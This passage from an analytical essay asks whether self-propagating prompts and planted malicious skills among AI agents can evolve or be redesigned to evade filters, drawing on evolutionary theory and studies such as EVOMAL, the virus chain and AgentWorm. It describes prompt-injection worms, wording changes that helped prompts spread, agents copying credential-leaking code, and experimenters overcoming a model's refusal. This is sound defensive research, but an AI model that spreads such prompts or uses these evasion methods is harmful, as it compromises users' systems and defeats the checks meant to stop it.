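When hosts try to evade a filter, how much of the increase in evasive copies comes from selection depends on how often their revisions work. In the freight company's second outbreak, 40 of the 100 hosts rewrote the prompt after hearing of rejections, and each host sent four copies. If all 40 revisions work, and the filter again stops one in ten evasive copies and nine in ten of the others, 144 evasive copies and 24 common ones get through. Rewriting raises the evasive share from zero to 40 percent, and filtering raises it to 86 percent. If only two of the 40 revisions work, rewriting raises the share to 2 percent and filtering raises it to about 16 percent. The hosts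 try equally hard in both cases, but selection accounts for about 14 of the 16 percentage points in the second, compared with 46 of the 86 in the first.

Campbell would have partly resisted the contrast. He argued that insight and foresight contain blind trial and error, with the thinker discarding bad ideas before acting. A host that considers ten wordings and sends one might fit this description, but the selection would occur only among drafts inside that host.

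### More and less Darwinian populations

Godfrey-Smith treats natural selection as a matter of degree in his 2009 book *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection*. Populations that meet the minimal conditions for natural selection can still differ in how much it explains about them. In what he calls paradigm cases, inheritance is reliable, small changes in an organism tend to make small differences to its success, and success depends mainly on the organism's own characteristics. In marginal cases, one or more of these features is weak.

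Intelligent revision can weaken three conditions for natural selection. If each host works out afresh how to persuade the next agent, the new copy reflects the host's knowledge more than the text it received, so less is inherited. A capable host may also get a clumsy text through by answering the next agent's objections, in which case the success owes little to the text. And a host that understands a filter can replace most of the text at once, producing a version that spreads far better or far worse than its parent.

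Godfrey-Smith also separates explaining why a trait is common from explaining how it came to exist. Selection can help explain a trait's origin when the trait takes several steps, because each step that spreads creates more copies in which the next can occur. If a prompt needs three changes to get past a defense reliably, and each helps a little, selection can make the first common and then the second, so that many copies already have both when the third occurs. If a model instead makes all three changes in one revision, the new version doesn't depend on those intermediate copies, and selection would explain almost nothing about where it came from.

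Revision doesn't always have this effect. If a host changes a few words and copies the rest, the new version inherits most of the old one. If most of the host's changes also fail, later hosts receive only the versions that survived, and the population remains fairly Darwinian even though intelligent systems do the copying.

### Where a revision arises and what becomes of it

The cases below differ in where the change arises, whether it aims at evasion and whether later copies inherit it.

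| Case | Where the change arises | Aim at evasion | Inheritance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model writes variants on an author's server | Outside the chain | Yes | Yes, after release, if hosts copy the text well enough |
| A host paraphrases for some other purpose | Inside the chain | No | Yes, as far as the next host keeps the wording |
| A host rewrites after a refusal | Inside the chain | Yes | Only in copies made from the new wording |
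| An agent passes lessons to its copies | Inside the chain, in notes that travel with the text or sit in files | Only if the lessons concern defenses | Yes, even if the text itself stays the same |

When a host rewrites a prompt after a refusal, it is easy to misjudge which later copies inherit the change. A host at the freight company might reword a notice for one customer whose system rejected it. That customer's agent stores the new wording and passes it on, but the host may still have the old wording on file and use it for its next ten notices. Only the copies descended from the reworded notice then carry the change.

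A model that writes variants for an author, as Kimi K2.5 did for the virus chain, is deliberately redesigning the prompt even if no person reads the drafts. However, easy drafting does not guarantee that a variant will evade defenses, since the search for prompts that could infect the warned newcomers failed.

### Copies of planted skills

Coding agents provide the best evidence about hosts that revise something without trying to evade a defense. Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *EVOMAL*, studied agents that write small programs, called skills, and keep them in a library for later tasks. For each new task, the software finds the five skills whose descriptions best match the task and shows the agent their code. The agent then writes its own skill, often using that code as a template. The researchers planted eight malicious skills among 232 harmless ones. Each malicious one looked like an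 ordinary tool but contained code that leaked credentials (fake ones, in the experiment). The wrapper around this code was designed to make an agent keep the code when imitating the skill.

Six models each worked through 153 software tasks with a skill library in which researchers had planted eight malicious skills. Each model wrote between 31 and 64 new skills that reproduced the planted material, equal to 20.3 to 41.8 percent of the number of tasks. Including the originals, the libraries then held 4.9 to 9.0 times as many malicious skills as the researchers had planted.

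The agents gave their copies new names and adapted them to the task at hand. They were trying to produce a working tool, but because of the new names, a blocklist containing every planted name flagged none of 275 infected copies. Selection played no part in this, since the blocklist missed every copy. A classifier meant to detect prompt injection flagged all eight planted skills but only 11 percent of the copies. The classifier was close to useless on this material, since it also flagged 43 percent of the harmless skills the agents wrote, so the drop is weak evidence that the copies had become harder to detect.

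The agents' revisions also affected how long an infection lasted. In another test, the researchers removed the planted skills after the first round and ran the agents for five more, replacing half the library with newly written skills each time. With Qwen3, the share of tasks that produced an infected skill rose to 68 percent. Gemma 4 ended at 29.4 percent, and Devstral held steady. The infection faded slowly with GPT-OSS and dropped to baseline immediately with MiniMax and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The immediate drop was surprising for DeepSeek, which had copied the planted material most often in the single-round test.

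Wu and colleagues explain the difference with the formula ρ = c · q · φ, where ρ is the average number of infected skills in the next round that descend from one infected skill in this round, c is the chance that an agent copies the material after reading it, q is the number of times per round that the software retrieves the skill, and φ is the fraction of new skills that stay in the library. An infection tends to die out if ρ is below 1. DeepSeek's skills were so specific to one task that the software stopped retrieving them for others. Qwen3 and Gemma 4 wrote more general skills, and the software still retrieved at least one infected skill in about 65 percent of tasks. The formula wrongly predicted that DeepSeek's infection would survive, and the researchers attribute the error to similar copies crowding one another out of the search results.

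A habit of writing general tools helped some infections last, although no agent wrote them for that purpose. This resembles selection, but the comparison is between models working in separate libraries. Selection among copies would require general copies to displace specific ones within the same library.

A planted skill also differs from a self-propagating prompt. Its harmful part is Python code, which spreads from task to task through a library instead of from agent to agent in messages. The wrapper is more like a prompt, since part of it is text that gets the reader to reproduce it. Without the wrapper, DeepSeek's rate fell from 41.8 percent to 11.1 percent, so much of the copying depended on something people had designed.

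The agents' rewriting also failed to get the material past a defense aimed at the copying itself. The researchers added four lines to the agents' standing instructions, telling them to distrust such wrappers and refuse to reproduce them. After five rounds, no model's infection rate was above 2.6 percent. That left very few copies to evolve, and the agents had no reason to look for a way around the instruction.

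### Adapting to obstacles and passing on lessons

Evidence about AI systems that respond to obstacles comes from less closely related research. In June 2026, a Toronto-led team described a worm that runs an open-weight language model, which anyone can download, on the machines it takes over. The team ran the worm 15 times on a network of 33 machines, including Linux and Windows computers and internet-connected devices. The worm generated a separate attack for each machine and adjusted it based on what it found there.

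A host that rewrites a prompt after a refusal would be adapting its wording in a similar way. But unlike the worm, which had its goal from the start, a prompt first has to persuade an agent that is working for somebody else. The worm also runs on stolen computing power, so no AI company can cut it off. Many of a prompt's hosts would depend on a company's model, and the company could change how that model behaves for all of them at once. And if each copy works out its attack from scratch, a success on one machine doesn't help the copies that descend from it.

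Notes from earlier copies could solve that. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026) of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, studied whether small models could copy themselves across cheap household devices. In one test, they gave new copies of a model the records of earlier copies. This raised the success rate from 45 percent to between 61 and 84 percent, according to the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. Digital Trends' *Anthropic warns of imminent self-replicating AI* gives the 84 percent figure for the fifth generation of Qwen3.5-9B, a model with nine billion parameters. The article compares the process to Lamarck's theory of evolution, in which offspring inherit traits their parents acquired during life.

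The copies were getting better at setting up the software a model needs to run, which is a very different task from evading a defense. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns of self-replicating AI worm threat that doesn't need data centers* notes that Anthropic did not test real-world security controls. In a separate test of spread between machines, the researchers deliberately left access open. The controlling model, GLM-5.2, ran on its own server and installed a much smaller model on the targets, so it was not copying itself.

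Still, the result shows how later copies could improve without selection. If each copy passes its notes to the next, every line of descent can get better even when all of them survive. A self-propagating prompt could improve in a similar way if hosts recorded failed attempts and sent the record along with the text. The next host could then avoid wording that a filter had caught. But the record would also make the message longer and give defenders something distinctive to look for.

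Bailey told Engadget that an AI botnet would have to retrain its own models before it could change its appearance and behavior, as some older worms do, and that Anthropic had not attempted this. A self-propagating prompt doesn't require this retraining, because only its text has to change, not its hosts' models.

### Whether AI only redistributes the work

Bailey argues more broadly that AI will take over work people already did. "It's not going to do new stuff," he said, though he expects it to change the economics between attackers and defenders. This seems right when the model runs on an author's server, since Stration's makers had already automated the creation of variants. A language model would let less skilled authors do something similar and extend the method from program code to persuasive text, but an author would still decide what to release.

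Varun Chandrasekaran of the University of Illinois says in AFP's *Anthropic Warns Of AI 'Worms' Spreading Across Smart Gadgets* (2026) that the biggest current threat comes from people who use AI to improve their attacks, and he cautions that nobody has independently verified Anthropic's work. Others quoted in Geo News' *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) disagree about how much the work matters. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said it had "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver was troubled by the possibility of a worm that can improvise ways to take over devices.

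The reply to Bailey depends on improvisation. If the hosts do the revising, the author no longer has to stay involved. That changes more than the cost of an attack, because the prompt might keep adapting after its author stops working on it. Conficker's infected machines could not have produced version C by themselves.

EVOMAL comes closest to supporting this view. The attacker in that study publishes the planted skills and then does nothing more, never learning what the agents are working on. With three of the six models, the infection outlived the planted skills. But Conficker's old versions also persisted without new work from their author. Adaptation to a defense without an author's involvement would be new, but EVOMAL's agents adapted the code only to their own tasks. The Toronto-led worm did adapt to obstacles, but people had built it to do so.

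A prompt would need hosts that can revise it and will still carry it. More capable models should be better at revising, but they might also be better at recognizing an attack and refusing to take part. EVOMAL offers some reason to doubt that more capable models are more resistant. The largest of its six models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, copied the planted material most often, and how often the others copied it did not track their size or general ability. However, copying a template takes little understanding of what the code is for. A host that rewrites a prompt to get past a filter has to recognize that someone is trying to stop the message, which gives it a reason to refuse.

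## How much copies vary and whether the changes are inherited

Selection can build on a change to a prompt only if later copies keep it, whether the host rewrote the prompt on purpose or garbled it by accident. Exact copying produces no changes, but with loose copying, the next copy may lose wording that helped the prompt evade defenses, or the instructions that made it spread.

In 1971, the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out how accurately a molecule must copy itself to keep the traits that made it successful. His result gives a rough idea of how accurately hosts would have to copy a prompt, although some of its assumptions don't hold for prompts.

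### The error threshold

Eigen's model describes a population in which one version, the master sequence, reproduces faster than the rest. Copying errors turn some of its offspring into other versions. In the notation of *Cancer quasispecies and stem-like adaptive aneuploidy*, the master reproduces itself at a net rate of QA − D, where A is its copying rate, Q is the probability that a copy is exact, and D is the rate at which copies disappear. If all versions disappear at the same rate, the master persists only when QA is greater than the copying rate of the others. Dividing by that rate gives

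Qσ > 1

where σ is the master's reproductive advantage over the other versions. The highest error rate that satisfies this condition is the error threshold.

Suppose a 300-word prompt spreads three times as fast as altered versions of it, and hosts miscopy each word 0.1 percent of the time. The chance of an exact copy is 0.999 to the power of 300, or about 0.74. Multiplying this by the advantage of 3 gives 2.2, which is above 1, so the prompt persists. In the simplest form of the model, it settles at about 61 percent of the population, and altered versions make up the rest. Selection can then act on many variants while the original survives.

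If hosts get 1 percent of words wrong, the chance of an exact copy falls to 0.05 and the product falls to 0.15, which is far too low. The threshold for this prompt is an error rate of about 0.37 percent, or one wrong word in 270.

A larger advantage helps surprisingly little, because at the 1 percent error rate the 300-word prompt would have to spread more than 20 times as fast as its rivals to persist. Shortening the prompt works better, since one of up to 109 words could persist at that error rate with the original advantage of 3.

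*The relationship between the error catastrophe, survival of the flattest* explains that past the error threshold, the population loses the master sequence and drifts among other versions. The population may still survive. *Quasispecies Made Simple* (Bull, Meyers and Lachmann, 2005) distinguishes this loss from extinction, which happens when errors leave too many copies unable to reproduce at all. A prompt that is three times as infectious as its rivals can still die out if each host infects fewer than one new host on average.

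### Fidelity when hosts paraphrase

A language model can change every word of a message and keep its meaning, so counting individual changes is less informative than it is for a molecule whose sequence has to stay the same. Bull and colleagues note that the error threshold depends on redundancy, meaning how many different sequences do the same job.

*Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes* calculates the copying error rate at which an example population of short RNA molecules would lose its favored shape. It treats all sequences that fold into that shape as equally fit. Because many errors leave the shape unchanged, the shape can persist at error rates too high to preserve any particular sequence.

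By the same reasoning, if only 40 words of the 300-word prompt matter, an error rate of 1 percent per word leaves them intact in 67 percent of copies, and the product is 2.0 instead of 0.15. If hosts rewrite the entire text but 90 percent of copies keep what the prompt needs to spread, the copy fidelity that matters here is 0.9 and the product is 2.7, even though no copy is exact.

Paraphrasing a prompt can preserve its ability to spread while removing wording that helped it evade a filter. Because paraphrase changes the wording, a filter that looks for particular phrases may miss some copies at every hop, even without selection. An evasive property is more likely to last if it lies in the prompt's argument or structure, which paraphrase tends to keep.

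Eigen's model also assumes that errors are accidental and affect each word separately. But a host can change a whole sentence at once or repair an earlier host's mistake. It can also change the text for a reason, which is called guided variation, so useful changes may be much more common than you would expect from the error rate.

Even a perfect copy can fail to spread if the agent saves it in the wrong file. In the virus chain, Papadopoulos and colleagues found that 88 percent of infected agents had stored the prompt in SOUL.md, the file that becomes part of an agent's standing instructions. These agents infected 55 percent of the newcomers they met. Agents that had stored it in other files infected only 17 percent, mostly because they never tried to pass it on.

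### Twenty hops in the virus chain

The most direct evidence about inherited changes comes from a longer version of the virus chain. Papadopoulos and colleagues used four prompts, one each to make the host advertise a cryptocurrency in a text file, mark files in the user's code, delete files from the user's home directory, and install a program from an unknown source. All four contained requests for word-for-word copying. In shorter runs, these requests had kept infection rates nearly constant after a small drop at the second hop.

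The researchers ran each prompt for 20 hops, with 20 sessions per hop. Between hops they wiped everything except SOUL.md, so the prompt could survive only in that file. They call this very artificial, but it let them follow changes by comparing one file per host. They measured similarity as the share of six-word sequences in a host's version that also appeared in the original.

This measure is sensitive to small changes. Replacing one word in the middle of a 300-word text alters six of its 295 sequences, and replacing every sixth word would bring the score to zero even if the meaning stayed the same. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a prompt has stopped working.

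All four prompts were still spreading at hop 20, but the installation and advertising prompts had accumulated changes. Hosts kept only part of the installation prompt. The advertising prompt split into two groups, one that had diverged completely from the original wording and another that stayed closer to it and changed gradually. Changes to the other two prompts appeared but soon died out, and most of the surviving versions were identical to the original.

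Chance could have removed many of the changed versions of those two prompts, so their disappearance doesn't show that selection acted against them. Suppose ten hosts carry a prompt and one of them has a new version that spreads exactly as well as the original. That host gets two of the next 20 sessions. If each session has a 55 percent chance of success, there is about a 20 percent chance that both fail and the new version disappears after one hop.

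The researchers then sorted the versions alive at hop 20 into strains and tested each strain for a single hop in 50 new sessions. They left out the code-marking prompt, which had only one slightly different strain. Some changed strains of the advertising and installation prompts spread better than the originals.

A strain can reach hop 20 by luck, but that luck would not carry over to new sessions, so the retest is better evidence of an inherited advantage than survival alone. Still, fifty sessions is a small sample. If a strain infects 25 of 50 newcomers, the 95 percent margin of error is about 14 percentage points either way, and about 20 points for the difference between two such strains. Picking the best of several strains also tends to exaggerate how good it is. Papadopoulos and colleagues warn that their error bars take the result of the previous hop as given, so spread over many hops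 is probably more variable than the bars suggest.

The successful changes included crediting the prompt to a named agent and adding a growing list of the agents that had carried it. In other cases, hosts turned an order into a conditional suggestion or added a section explaining why each new host should consciously choose to continue. Some versions of the advertising prompt also invited later hosts to change it. If they did, selection would have had more variants to act on.

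Language models wrote these changes, which don't look like random errors. A host that adds a reason to trust the prompt may well have done so because it predicted this would persuade the next agent. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from which changes the hosts made, before selection acted. The retest can't show whether hosts' changes tended to help, because it included only strains that had lasted to hop 20. The researchers would also have had to test the changed versions that died out.

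The larger limitation is that these runs had no added defense. They provide some evidence that copies can inherit changes that help a prompt spread, but none that they can inherit changes that help it evade defenses. The softer wording comes closest to evasion, since newcomers may have followed it when they would have refused an order. Other changes could make a prompt easier to block. For example, a filter could easily spot a list of previous carriers that grows at every hop.

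### Messages that fade at each hop

Papadopoulos and colleagues also tested prompts meant to implant a belief, such as that AI systems deserve moral consideration or that a particular country should dominate the world. In runs of up to ten hops, they counted an agent as infected if its files were likely to make it pass something on, whether or not the belief had survived. They then asked the infected agents questions designed to reveal the belief, and a language model judge scored the answers from 0 (no sign of it) to 2 (clear adoption).

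For some prompts, the belief score fell while the infection rate held steady. One prompt began by saying that agents owed their existence to American technology and ended as a remark that they depended on Linux machines. Another kept its image of a chain of minds but lost its position on AI rights. This happened partly because hosts merged the prompt with the default instructions already in SOUL.md and retold it in their own words, often in a form that other agents would find more acceptable.

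The researchers had bred six other belief prompts in a team of agents working on a shared coding project. When they moved these to the virus chain, two failed to infect the first newcomer and one faded within a few hops. The remaining three lasted all ten hops, but their belief scores were low and slowly declined.

These prompts underwent something like an error catastrophe without going extinct. The chain removed every copy that had lost the ability to spread, but not copies that had lost the belief, so the belief could drift. An author who wanted to spread the belief would consider this a failure. A filter that screened for the belief would also start missing copies, but only because they no longer contained what it was meant to block.

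Loose copying can also stop the spread. In another experiment, Papadopoulos and colleagues built a private imitation of Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. A prompt had to get from a post into an agent's files and then into a new post by that agent. Some posts infected the first agent, but it usually posted a diluted version influenced by the philosophical discussions already on the site, and no second agent became infected. The researchers had some success only when an installation script, instead of the agent, wrote the prompt into SOUL.md. With Gemini 3 Flash as the host, one such prompt completed a hop about 60 percent of the time.

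*AgentWorm* compares copying by file with copying by model more systematically. Its multi-hop test used 90 chains of up to five hops, 30 for each of three routes. Chains averaged 4.1 hops when hosts passed on a link to a web page, with a success rate of 86 percent per hop, and 4.8 hops when they recommended a downloadable skill, with a rate of 96 percent. On both routes, a file carried the full text, so the hosts could not degrade it. When a host's model had to write the text out again, chains averaged 3.0 hops and the success rate per hop was 74 percent.

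The rewritten text also became weaker, even though the procedure included a word-by-word check of the new host's copy. An instruction from a coordinator turned into a suggestion from a peer, and the directions for changing the next agent's configuration became vaguer.

The shorter chains do not prove that later copies were less infectious. If the first hop always succeeded and every later hop had the same 74 percent chance, chains would still average about 3.0 hops. The changes in wording are better evidence of decline, but they are also ambiguous, because softer language was among the changes that helped prompts in the virus chain. A success rate of 74 percent would not end an outbreak by itself, because a host that met four new agents would still infect about three of them.

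*AgentWorm* notes that rewriting should help a prompt get past a filter that looks for an exact string. The two routes that spread furthest lack this advantage because they copy the prompt by link. Every host receives the same file, so selection has no variants to act on. But whoever controls a linked page can redesign the prompt for every later host by editing that page, much as Conficker's author could update infected machines.

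Fading can happen even without an explicit message to copy. In *Thought Virus*, a prompt biased one agent toward a concept using words with no obvious connection to that concept. The bias spread through a network of six agents, weakening along the way but not disappearing.

### Texts that people copied on Facebook

The largest record of people copying texts by hand comes from Facebook. In *Information Evolution in Social Networks*, Adamic, Lento and colleagues (2014) studied 4,087 texts that users posted as status updates a total of more than 460 million times between April 2009 and October 2011. Most of the texts asked readers to repost them. Facebook had no "Share" button for these posts yet, so people copied and pasted the text, and sometimes edited it. *The Effects of Evolutionary Adaptations on Spreading Processes in Complex Networks* (2018) observes that copying and pasting no longer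 makes sense now that people can share a post directly. Direct sharing reproduces the text exactly, which removes most of the variation that the earlier study measured.

Adamic and colleagues defined a text's mutation rate as the share of copies that contained new edits, which they identified by comparing each post with earlier ones by the user's friends. A popular text about the cost of health care had a mutation rate of 0.11, so 89 percent of its copies were exact. Under Eigen's condition, a version copied this faithfully would need an advantage of only about 12 percent to persist. The few texts with rates above 0.5 asked people to add something of their own, such as a child's birth weight.

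Later copies inherited many of the edits. The health-care text asked people to keep it up for the rest of the day. Some users changed this to 24 hours, and the new wording spread through copies of their versions. Differences from the original generally grew each time the text was copied.

Edits were more common at the beginning and end of a text than in the middle, whereas in Eigen's model they are spread evenly over the words. A four-word sequence from the middle of a text's most popular version appeared in 70 percent of its other versions, compared with 59 percent for the opening sequence and 50 percent for the last. People often missed the beginning or end when they selected the text, or added something there after pasting it. Doubling the length of a text would therefore not necessarily double the number of errors.

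Most edits made little difference to how well a text spread. The popularity of different versions closely matched a model in which every post is equally likely to produce another copy, whatever its wording. In that model, a version can become common just because it appeared early. Adamic and colleagues acknowledge that other processes can produce similar patterns, but the model also fit a second measure well, how unequally copies were distributed among versions.

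However, versions that contained any of the four most widespread repost requests had, on average, at least 1.4 times as many copies as versions of the same text without them. Versions that had accidentally picked up labels from Facebook's buttons were only a quarter as popular as those that hadn't. Useful phrases also moved between texts, as macros had moved between Word viruses. One such phrase, a dare claiming that most readers wouldn't repost the message, appeared in 144 texts. In 102 of them, the person who introduced it had already used it in another text or had a friend who had.

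Copy fidelity did not seem to improve. Mutation rates stayed constant over time, and texts with low rates were not copied more overall than texts with high rates. By contrast, the prompts bred for the virus chain had shifted toward requests for exact copying. People may have been better than language models at keeping a message recognizable when they edited it, and most people pasted it unchanged.

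Altered versions of the health-care text also reached people who would probably have rejected the original. On a scale from −2 for very liberal to +2 for very conservative, people who posted the health-care version averaged −0.87, while those who posted a version complaining about taxes averaged 0.97. Other versions joked about beer or zombies, and 93 percent of the people who posted a version on another subject had a friend who had already posted the health-care one. This is the study's closest parallel to getting past a defense, because a changed text succeeded where the original would probably have failed. But the people who wrote these versions changed the text deliberately, since a typing error would not turn a plea for health care into a complaint about taxes. Selection may then have helped the versions spread among conservatives.

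## Who learns that a copy was blocked

On the Tuesday of the freight company's first outbreak, its filter stopped 344 copies of the prompt, 342 of them the common version. The hosts that had sent them received no notice. The variant still rose from 5 to 32 percent of the hosts, because blocked copies could not spread further. Selection among copies doesn't require anyone to learn that a copy was blocked, so it can work against a defense that nobody outside the company knows about.

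But selection doesn't show why a copy was blocked. The surviving copies might lack a phrase that the filter looks for, and they might also be shorter or more polite than the rest. If later copies inherit all of these features, the features will all become more common, although only the missing phrase helps copies get past the filter. The next change is no more likely than before to affect the part that the filter checks.

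An author who knows that a filter reacts to one sentence can rewrite just that sentence. Feedback here means information about which versions a defense blocked and why, provided it reaches whatever produces the next version. An author can get it by testing drafts on a copy of the defense, receiving signals from the outbreak, or reading what defenders publish. F-Secure believed that Stration's controllers watched public scanning services, and Conficker's author could have counted the machines that checked for updates.

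### How much information selection can add

The physicist David MacKay calculated how much information selection can add to a population in one generation, in a 1999 paper and a 2003 textbook. *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript* (Worden, 2022) describes the calculation and disputes part of it. The unit is the bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. In one of Worden's examples, a species with equal numbers of blue-eyed and brown-eyed members gains one bit if it becomes entirely blue-eyed.

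In MacKay's model, a genome has G positions, each good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles by reproduction, and then the less fit half dies. If variation comes only from mutation, the population gains at most about one bit per generation. If each child combines the genomes of two parents, the gain is on the order of √G bits.

Recombination matters so much because it keeps the children varied. In a random population whose genomes have G positions, fitness has a spread on the order of √G, and removing the lower half raises the average by a similar amount. Mixing two parents' genomes restores most of that spread, so the next generation can gain as much again. Without mixing, descendants of a few successful individuals take over, and further gains depend on new mutations. √G is 10,000 for a genome with 100 million positions and about 17 for a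 300-word prompt, counting each word as a position.

Prompts are closer to the case without recombination. In the virus chain, each newcomer meets one infected agent and copies one text. Texts sometimes mix, as when phrases moved between Facebook posts or hosts merged a prompt with the instructions already in SOUL.md. But MacKay's higher figure requires mixing between two parents in every generation, and it requires each good feature to add to fitness regardless of the other features.

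Worden calls this last assumption absurd for living things. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell stops if one enzyme fails, so fitness behaves more like a product than a sum. The same is true of a prompt, which spreads only if it gets past the filter, persuades the agent, ends up in a file the agent will read again, and gets the agent to send it on.

Worden's own limit, first published in 1995, is log₂(N/2) bits per generation, where N is the number of offspring per mating pair. He argues that it holds with or without recombination, but concedes that his proof is not rigorous. MacKay had objected that Worden treats an individual's chance of reproducing as fixed by its genes, regardless of the competition. That assumption is fairly reasonable for prompts, since whether a filter stops one copy usually doesn't depend on the other copies.

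N/2 is the number of offspring per parent. A prompt has one parent, so the corresponding limit is the logarithm of the number of copies each host sends. Four copies per host would give two bits per hop, so a version's share of the hosts could at most quadruple with each hop if the total number of hosts stayed the same. (The freight company's variant exceeded this limit on Tuesday because the filter also cut the number of hosts from 100 to 56.) Even if its share quadruples with every hop, a variant that starts as one copy in a million needs at least ten hops to take over. A larger outbreak is more likely to contain a useful variant, but the variant's share won't rise any faster.

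These limits apply to the information selection adds, not to what a host or an author already knows. An author who learns only whether a draft passed gets at most one bit per test, but can run many tests in an evening. A written explanation of why a draft failed can contain far more than one bit.

Worden also allows for short bursts above his limit. If moles lost their eyes but kept the genes for making them, a descendant could regain eyes within a few generations. Something similar might happen with prompts. The host model can already write persuasively, so a small change to a prompt could draw on that ability without selection having to build it.

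### Redesign with complete transcripts

The warning that protected newcomers in the virus chain provides a test of how much good feedback helps a reviser. Papadopoulos and colleagues had generated the warning, one paragraph at the end of the default SOUL.md, in a single attempt without refining it. They then tried to breed versions of their four action prompts that could spread among warned agents running Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.

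Their breeding procedure starts with nine prompts and tests each over two hops, with three sessions per hop. Kimi K2.5 then writes three revisions of each of the three best prompts. For every revision, Kimi receives the full transcript of the parent prompt's most successful run and instructions to identify the prompt's weaknesses. In this experiment, its input therefore included the newcomers' refusals and the information that it had to get past a warning.

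After 15 generations, none of the more than 150 prompts had spread beyond one hop. Most failed to persuade even the first newcomer. Occasionally a newcomer carried out the requested action but refused to pass the prompt on. One version of the cryptocurrency prompt spread one hop about 5 percent of the time.

The result is evidence against self-propagating prompts evolving easily, because the procedure selected among drafts and still found nothing that kept spreading. It is also evidence against easy redesign, because Kimi had better feedback than most real authors would get, could change any amount of the text, and did not have to keep an outbreak going while it worked.

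According to Papadopoulos and colleagues, the failure occurred because every successful prompt they could generate depended on an explicit instruction to spread, which agents had been warned to look for. Without a clear instruction, hosts stopped passing the prompt on. A reviser could therefore learn from the transcripts what had exposed the prompt and still be unable to remove it. Feedback is much more useful when the defense reacts to something that is not essential to spreading, such as the parts of the Stration worm that antivirus signatures recognized.

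The search was small, though. If the attempts were independent and each had a 2 percent chance of success, all 150 would fail about one time in twenty. A very large outbreak could contain versions that this search would miss, although accidental changes should succeed less often than Kimi's deliberate ones. The two-hop test could also miss a good prompt by chance. A prompt that infected a quarter of the newcomers would fail to complete both hops about two times in three. Chance is unlikely to be the main explanation here, since such a prompt should have infected the first newcomers fairly often.

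Papadopoulos and colleagues tried this only with Haiku 4.5. They do not rule out that a more sophisticated prompt would work, such as one built on a jailbreak, a text that gets a model to ignore its rules. Kimi was poor at producing jailbreaks and tended to write openly self-propagating prompts. A similar search against Claude Sonnet 4.6, with an empty SOUL.md and no warning, also failed. The researchers conclude that defenders currently have a large advantage. They also conclude that slight changes to the warning would probably defeat a more determined attacker, but this is a prediction, since the search ran against one fixed warning.

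### Two AI revisers

A better reviser might have made more progress. The population search had already failed at the easier task of finding a file-deleting prompt that would spread among Haiku 4.5 agents without the warning. Towards the end of the project, Papadopoulos and colleagues gave this task to Claude Code, a coding agent running on the larger model Claude Opus 4.6.

Claude Code worked on one prompt at a time. It wrote a version, ran the two-hop test, read the transcripts and revised the text. When a version did well, Claude Code tried it over five hops, and stopped once the prompt had spread through all five. It found a version that worked on Haiku 4.5, where the population search had found none.

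The researchers suggest that Claude Code adapted to the feedback more efficiently. But they had changed the model along with the method, and Opus may have been better at the task. They could not separate the two explanations by using Opus in the population search, because Opus refused too often.

The comparison doesn't show how much transcripts help either, since both revisers had them. Kimi saw only the parent prompt's best run, while Claude Code had access to the transcripts of its test runs and could build on its own earlier attempts. To measure that, somebody would have to give the same model transcripts in one search and only scores in another. The population search had produced the other three action prompts, so the difference in success comes from a single prompt.

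Still, this success makes the failure against the warning less conclusive. Papadopoulos and colleagues report using only the population search against the warning, so nobody knows whether Claude Code would have gotten past it.

An author who relies on a commercial model may also struggle to get its help. Claude Code refused the task by default, so the experimenters first had to overcome its refusal. They found the newer Opus 4.7 much more cautious. They chose Kimi for the population search because it is an open model and rarely refused.

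### What deployed defenses reveal

Outside a laboratory, an author may get no transcript. If a filter silently drops a message, the author sees only that a copy did not arrive, which can also happen for other reasons. In the virus chain without added defenses, hosts that had the prompt in SOUL.md failed to infect the newcomer in 45 percent of sessions. Papadopoulos and colleagues attribute 23 percentage points of this to the host, which might never have mentioned the prompt, and 22 to the newcomer, which might have refused it. An author who knew only that these copies had failed would have about an even chance of fixing the wrong problem.

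Making the prompt more acceptable to newcomers would have done little for copies that hosts had stored in other files, since the newcomer caused the failure in only 14 percent of those sessions. Some agents forgot to pass a prompt on when they found unfinished coding tasks among their files. Selection works in such cases even if nobody knows why the other versions failed, because a version that hosts remember to send leaves more copies.

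An author who does get a signal back can still misjudge how far a prompt has spread. Some hosts of the installation prompt inspected the program before running it, so fewer hosts installed it than became infected. An author who counted installations would have underestimated the spread.

Agents that refuse in conversation reveal much more to the sender than a silent filter does. One warned newcomer in the virus chain listed the requests that had made it suspicious, and another said that the mention of cryptocurrency made the message look like an attack. The second agent also apologized in case it had misread a genuine test. Silent blocking has a drawback in such cases, because a sender with a legitimate message also needs to know why the agent rejected it.

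These explanations reach the host that sent the message, but an author outside the chain may never see them. The host may not use them to improve the prompt, either. In many sessions, a newcomer that had been warned persuaded the infected agent to rewrite its SOUL.md and remove the prompt. One former host left itself a note in that file describing the prompt's tactics and advising more skepticism. These hosts gave up the prompt, whereas hosts in the freight company's second outbreak reworded it when they heard about rejected notices.

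An author who wants reliable feedback can test in private. Anyone can download some of the detectors that defenders use, including one that the security company ProtectAI released in 2024. OpenClaw's default SOUL.md is also public, so an author could set up similar agents and read every refusal, much as the experimenters did. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports that defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections fail against stronger attacks adapted to them. This is a serious problem for any defense that an author can study at leisure, although a self-propagating prompt must also get each agent it fools to pass it on.

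Private testing helps only as far as the test system resembles the real one. Two of the belief prompts bred in the coding team failed immediately in the virus chain, and Papadopoulos and colleagues thought this was mainly because the coding agents lacked the default SOUL.md. A company that added its own unpublished instructions could make an author's tests unreliable in the same way.

Circulating copies encounter the actual defense, including its unpublished parts. Hiding the defense's instructions or its reasons for a refusal can therefore slow an author, but it does not protect against selection among the copies.

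Prompt authors can also learn from published research. Papadopoulos and colleagues printed their warning in full, so companies can copy it and attackers can test prompts against it. A host with web access could also read it, and would then know as much about that defense as an author outside the chain.

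## Waiting for an evasive variant compared with redesigning the prompt

Even an author who knows why a filter blocked a prompt needs time to write and test a new version. Meanwhile, a large outbreak keeps making copies, and one of them may evade the filter. The model below estimates how long each process takes, but it is only an illustration because nobody has measured most of its inputs.

### How long the copies take

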